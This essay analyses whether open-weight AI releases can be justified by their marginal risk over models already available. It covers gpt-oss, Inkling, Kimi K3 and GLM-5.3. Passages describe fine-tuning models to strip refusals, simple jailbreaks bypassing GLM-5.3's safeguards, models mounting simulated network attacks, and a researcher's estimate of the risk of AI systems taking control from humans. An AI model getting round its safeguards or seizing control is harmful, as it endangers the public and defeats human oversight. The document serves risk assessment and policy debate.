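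The ease of using gpt-oss, however, increases its marginal risk. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b so that it runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. R1-0528 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 about a trillion, so both need far more hardware. Even if all three models had identical test scores, gpt-oss would give the same ability to more people, and more people could afford to retrain it. Wallace and colleagues note that their scores don't account for how easy a model is to fine-tune and run.

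The baseline also changed during the assessment. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out. OpenAI says that because of these two models' advances, gpt-oss no longer significantly moved the open-weight frontier. SecureBio had already finished its work and never tested them, so the claim that they matched gpt-oss comes from OpenAI's own follow-up. OpenAI was right to include models that people could already download, but an assessment of the same gpt-oss a few weeks earlier might have found a larger marginal risk.

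The scores are rough because most tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins for steps in an attack, and some confidence intervals are several points wide, as large as the differences being measured. "Within noise" can therefore mean that two models are equal or that the test is too small to separate them. Wallace and colleagues call the marginal risk small but warn that the results are noisy and that developers should also consider absolute risk. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the "net new harm" from the release as limited.

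### The outside review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its fine-tuning method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR, which published its own account, saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another OpenAI model, o4-mini.

For METR's review, OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, either for drawing out dangerous capabilities or for adding tests. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to how the draft and final paper differed on thresholds.

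METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | Fixed the test and reran all models |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added procedures with deliberate errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | Published plots |
| State the attacker's assumed skills, data and computing | Described them in the paper |
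| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Publish clear criteria for High and justify the use of ProtocolQA | Explained ProtocolQA's value but did not publish the criteria |

METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. The missing criteria are a serious gap. Before the review, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Whether a model counted as High could therefore depend on that one test, and outsiders could not tell whether failing it was enough to keep a model below High.

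OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. The model card gives expert scores for individual tests, so readers can see where gpt-oss fell short, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI combines those results into a rating. The evidence that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 is therefore much easier to check than the claim that both were below High.

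The published counts of recommendations don't quite fit together. OpenAI reports 22 from all reviewers, of which it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. METR writes that OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 as adopted, although METR's own table adds up to 8. Subtracting METR's figures from the total would leave five recommendations from the other reviewers, with two adopted. But it would also leave six urgent ones among those five, which is impossible, so OpenAI and METR must have counted or graded some items differently. (METR may also have misread the card, where nine is the number of urgent items adopted from all reviewers.)

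One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test is an imperfect guide to real laboratory work. OpenAI kept the test, reasoning that removing it would leave a major gap. Keeping it was probably better than dropping it, because the biology rating depended heavily on laboratory debugging.

### Later releases and Inkling

Later in 2025, OpenAI released two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They classify content using a safety policy that the user supplies, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*. They are a weak example of OpenAI using the marginal-risk argument again, because both are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model fine-tuned from one below the High capability threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless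 OpenAI has reason to expect a significant gain in capability.

Thinking Machines, the company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, made a new marginal-risk argument for releasing open weights in 2026. It published the weights of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and audio, on July 15, and those of the smaller Inkling-Small on July 30. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company explained that because neither model was among the most capable available, it mainly considered whether they would add "material incremental risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models. It concluded that this was unlikely.

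Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, ran them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tests, and found no new uplift. The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it describes only removing refusals, whereas OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to improve at the dangerous tasks. The omission may not have changed much in hacking, where OpenAI's extra training barely helped. It is harder to dismiss in biology, where OpenAI attributed most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browsing tool, and Thinking Machines doesn't say whether its versions had a comparable tool.

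Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI covered weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, those assessing capabilities found none that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models, and those assessing safeguards found that Inkling's were not meaningfully weaker than those models'. Only FAR.AI's work directly addressed the kinds of danger OpenAI had tested.

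Readers have to take most of this on trust. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) contains dozens of general scores but none for dangerous biology or hacking tasks, and the company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) has none either. The company doesn't name the models it used as the baseline in those domains, or give expert scores, margins of error or the attacker's budget. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, said Inkling's card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

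The cards include refusal scores. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, which tests responses to harmful requests, Inkling scored 78.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. These scores are useful to a business that wants a well-behaved chatbot, but they measure the unaltered model, so they can't support a claim about what an attacker could do after fine-tuning.

The general scores offer some indirect support. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Inkling scored 63.8% and Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%. OpenAI had found that weak general task performance limited gpt-oss's hacking ability, so a model well behind GLM 5.2 on such tasks is unlikely to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The scores are much less reassuring about biology, where specialist knowledge matters more. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reports that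 the company used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. That makes a similar level of ability plausible but not certain.

Thinking Machines accepts that finding no advance on the frontier of dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether image and audio input, easy customisation or wider access could make harmful abilities easier to use. On access, it argues that people can already download models of comparable or greater strength. This is partly persuasive for Inkling-Small, since DeepSeek V4 Flash is about the same size and has the same overall score on one general index. But this argument again compares the release with existing models, and Thinking Machines sets no absolute level of danger at which it would refuse to publish.

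In the longer term, Thinking Machines plans to widen access in stages, from monitored use to hosted fine-tuning to published weights, as evidence accumulates and defenders prepare. Inkling, however, became available for hosted fine-tuning and for download on the same day. The company promises a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping, and says its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier.

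Thinking Machines also hopes to remove dangerous biological knowledge before release by filtering the training data. OpenAI had discouraging results when it cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. After removing refusals from both models, it found gpt-oss about as good at biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut. Removing the dangerous documents altogether might work better, and Thinking Machines cites early research in which it did. If filtering withstood later fine-tuning, developers would have a safeguard that still works after the weights are published, and they would depend less on the argument that equally dangerous models are already available.

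## Outside arguments over whether the comparison justifies release

### What withholding a model achieves

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is exactly as good at planning a cyberattack as one people can already download. If the developer keeps the weights private, an attacker will do the same damage with the other model. Withholding the weights prevents no harm, but it stops a hospital from running the new model on its own computers and researchers from studying it.

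This is the best argument for judging a release by its marginal risk, and it is hard to fault when applied to a single developer that can't change what others have published. Tse and colleagues accept its central point, that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible.

The same comparison applies to the benefits, though. The hospital can download the existing model too, so the new one helps only if it is better in a way that matters to the hospital. It might have a freer licence, better Portuguese or a supplier the hospital trusts, none of which helps an attacker much. Other improvements, such as running on cheaper hardware, help both. A developer that subtracts the baseline from the risks but not from the benefits makes the release look better than it is.

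### How small increases add up

In a hypothetical example, a test scores models' dangerous skills out of 100. Specialists think a model that scores 60 could guide a novice through an attack. The best open-weight model scores 42. Every developer will publish a model that scores at most 5 points above the best one already available, a margin chosen because the test can't reliably detect smaller differences.

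| Release | Score | Gain over the best available model | Gain over the original 42 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 4 | 4 | Publish |
| B | 50 | 4 | 8 | Publish |
| C | 54 | 4 | 12 | Publish |
| D | 58 | 4 | 16 | Publish |
| E | 62 | 4 | 20 | Publish |

All five developers apply the rule correctly, but by the end anyone can download a model above the danger line. Nobody decided that a 20-point increase was acceptable, and the same rule would have blocked the release if one developer had gone straight from 42 to 62.

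The developer of E can still truthfully say that withholding E would leave the world with D, which is nearly as dangerous. The problem is the rule, which lets the baseline move. Measuring every model against the original 42 would have stopped the series at B, and a fixed ceiling of 60 would have stopped it at E.

Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable, and they want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. OpenAI's researchers had likewise advised developers to consider absolute risk. Seven weeks later, Meta made gpt-oss part of its baseline, so the small biological capability that gpt-oss may have added no longer counted as marginal risk.

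### Developers as one another's baseline

The rule in the example does not require anyone to have judged the earlier models safe. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, saw this problem in the gpt-oss release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they write that OpenAI's approach may seem sensible but relies on "a moving target". They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

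They also object that OpenAI decided on the release without external oversight. This is a little harsh, since OpenAI did bring in outside reviewers, though not to judge that decision.

Developers soon began using one another's models as baselines. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese models, Meta compared Code World Model with gpt-oss, and the next developer could cite Code World Model. The scores are real, because OpenAI and Meta tested the rival models themselves. But a developer can make such a comparison without explaining why the shared level of risk is acceptable. OpenAI also checked gpt-oss against its own High threshold, a step that a developer using gpt-oss as a baseline can skip.

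The marginal-risk comparison gives a great deal of influence to the least careful capable developer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can consider a model too dangerous to release openly while another releases an equivalent one with minimal evaluation. After that, the first company's caution prevents much less harm, and its marginal-risk calculation will favour release.

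Even careful developers may measure marginal risk differently. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that results can mislead without a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. Marginal risk also depends on the attacker. A well-funded team that already runs a trillion-parameter model gains almost nothing from gpt-oss-120b, while a student with access to one suitable chip may gain a lot. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, including technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. That would at least stop developers from seeing the results and then choosing the attacker for whom the model adds least.

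### The complaint that open models stay behind

Some critics think the comparison holds open models back too much. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, describes an unspoken consensus at OpenAI and Meta that only closed models belong at the frontier. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the best closed models, and released the stronger, closed GPT-5 two days later. Meta, meanwhile, was delaying its largest open model and suggesting it might keep later models closed.

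Marginal risk has a logical problem as a standard for release. If developers may publish only models that add little risk beyond existing ones, none of them can publish the first open model at a new level of dangerous capability. They have to wait for a less cautious developer to do it, or count closed models in the baseline and release only models less capable than those.

The commentary calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a few companies and cannot inspect or adapt them. Its author would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if evidence showed, with a minimum level of confidence, that it posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't address. The author would also accept, if necessary, a requirement for outside evaluations and a documented release decision, which makes the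 proposal less permissive than it sounds.

The commentary also claims that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That was defensible for hacking in August 2025, when OpenAI's specially trained gpt-oss could not complete any of its simulated network attacks unaided, but it is much harder to defend after the tests of 2026.

The gap between open and closed models is also fairly short. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it at 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI sees some value in the delay, because defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The delay looks useful for software, since defenders can spend those months finding and patching flaws, but a few months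 would help much less against a new pathogen.

### Greenblatt's weighing of deaths against safety research

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, quantified the trade-off soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had said it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, Greenblatt considers what would happen if developers published the weights of models that really could help amateurs make biological weapons.

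Greenblatt estimates about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than in a world where no such model is open and closed ones have good safeguards. Most of the total comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Covid killed around 30 million people, and he thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of something similar by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase nearer 0.3 points or deadlier pandemics. He stresses that the figure is very uncertain because it depends on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

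At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of opening the weights are worth that much.

He still thinks such releases would probably do more good than harm, because he is more worried that AI systems will eventually take control from humans. He puts the chance of that at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from this and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights could reduce the danger by letting safety researchers outside the companies retrain models and study their internals, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

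With these numbers, 20 percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, so a year of open release would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the larger risk by more than one part in 16,000. The argument therefore depends on whether open weights reduce that risk at all. Greenblatt acknowledges that they also help outsiders make AI more capable in general, which he thinks is probably bad.

One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the full DeepSeek R1 and mostly worked with much smaller models. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by opening small models and keeping the most dangerous ones closed. Greenblatt replied that researchers do use 70-billion-parameter models and will probably move to larger ones, but agreed that the benefit is uncertain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues,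 2026) gives his side some support by citing independent safety research that R1's release made possible.

Greenblatt does not campaign for these releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He thinks people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them either, but should hold companies to their published safety policies. His view would change once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or copy themselves and survive without human help. His case would also be weaker if safety researchers had better access to closed models.

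His figure of 100,000 deaths a year is the harm from having any open models at this level. A developer using marginal risk would attribute nearly all of those deaths to the first such model and almost none to the second, even if attackers used both.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, intensified the argument in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model's debut triggered an industry letter defending open weights. Microsoft published the letter, dated July 24, as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI also signed, and by August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories.

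The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose a ban, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparably capable models. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while many independent teams can examine an open model and fix the problems they find.

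This is a different defence from marginal risk. A company that says its model gives attackers almost nothing new can't easily say that it gives defenders a lot, unless it can point to a benefit that only defenders gain.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on July 27 in a statement on the company's website. He says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agrees with the signatories about competition and customer control, but disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main worry is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

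Amodei also says that open-weight models potentially carry more risk than closed ones because developers can't easily monitor or restrict them and released weights "cannot be withdrawn". His claim covers open weights in general, not only models near the frontier, but he proposes a narrower remedy of mandatory safety testing for all "sufficiently capable" models, open or closed. Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells closed models that compete with open ones, though the testing rule would also apply to its own products.

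Developers cannot recall published weights, which matters for marginal risk because the comparison can turn out to be wrong. Two models may score equally at release, and six months later somebody may discover that one responds far better to retraining. A company that had kept the weights could then restrict access. The tests are rough enough that developers should count irreversibility as a risk of publishing, even when they measure a marginal risk of about zero.

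### Whether the baseline is already dangerous

Government testers have published useful evidence on hacking. Their starting point was GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026 and which CAISI (2026) judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In July the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. These are the main results from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

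| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench, tasks in which the model gained full control of the target program, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Simulated corporate network attack, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Same attack, completed runs out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 (the two best) |

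ExploitBench measures how far a model gets toward turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. The simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from the one completed run that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

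The marginal risk these results suggest depends on the baseline. Kimi K3 is far behind the best American models, which suggests a low marginal risk, but the institutes measured those models' full ability by switching off external safeguards that are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 was also clearly more capable than GLM-5.2, which an attacker could already download and modify.

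Zhipu raised the baseline again in August with GLM-5.3. Zhipu reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). But in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a broader index from the research organisation Epoch AI and finds that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models but scores where the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier.

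Open-weight models' half-year lag is not very reassuring when closed models have improved so quickly. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built attacks that compromised six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing. Loading a web page would have been enough to let an attacker read a victim's files and steal saved passwords. The experiment measures danger much more directly than a benchmark score does, though it doesn't show that criminals have carried out such attacks.

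*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.3 conducted for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The result deserves some caution because Anthropic is a competitor, but it is consistent with government testing by CAISI, which reported that the previous version, GLM-5.2, had safeguards that allowed help with developing exploits.

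For hacking, the baseline is already dangerous, even to someone with a fully updated browser. There is much less independent evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but this does not show how much the model could help an attacker. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its hacking results.

Releasing a second model as capable as the first also does some harm that comparing their scores leaves out. If only one dangerous model exists, hosting sites and cloud companies can make it somewhat harder to find by removing it, but once there are five, removing one achieves very little.

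### Proposed alternatives

Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations propose tiered release, in which more capable models face stricter conditions and developers might give the most dangerous weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Tse and colleagues propose a similar system with three zones. Green models can have a full open release. Yellow models get restricted or staged access, for example through an API or for vetted researchers. Developers suspend the release of red models, which cross a fixed danger threshold.

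Staging gives a developer time to find problems while it can still change its plans. Zhipu, which co-wrote the framework, cites GLM-5.3 as an example. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners. Defenders also benefited because the company published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 open-source projects, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports.

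But two weeks is short, and the restrictions stopped mattering once the weights were public. Under the framework, a model qualifies for full open release only if the risk remains broadly acceptable after people remove its safeguards. GLM-5.3 probably does not meet that condition, given what it did to Firefox two months later.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat relevant tests after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. This would cover developers that release a model's weights after testing it only as a closed product, as Meta did when it inferred Muse Glimmer's hacking risk from Muse Spark. Retesting helps less with changes made after release. If somebody finds a better way to retrain a released model, the developer can use new tests to warn defenders and guide its next release, but it can't recall the old one. Retesting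 also doesn't address cumulative risk if each new test uses the latest models as its baseline.

An absolute limit deals with that problem more directly. In the framework, the comparison helps determine how much testing a release needs, while the red lines apply regardless of what other models are available. Tse and colleagues would set the limits lower for open models than for closed ones, because attackers can modify open models freely. One weakness is that they allow lighter testing for models well below the closed frontier. As that frontier rises, such models can still be dangerous, so preventing dangerous releases depends mostly on the red lines.

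Absolute limits are harder to apply than comparisons. A developer can run two models through the same test and report the difference, but to show that a model is below a danger line, the developer must rule out abilities the test may have missed. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

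A limit that only some developers observe also brings back the problem that an equally capable model may be available elsewhere. If one company withholds models that score above 60 and a rival publishes one that scores 62, the first company's restraint prevents little further harm, while its users lose the benefits. Amodei proposes to solve this by making testing mandatory worldwide, which would require China's agreement. He thinks China may agree to testing for biological weapons risks because it has its own reasons to fear those weapons.
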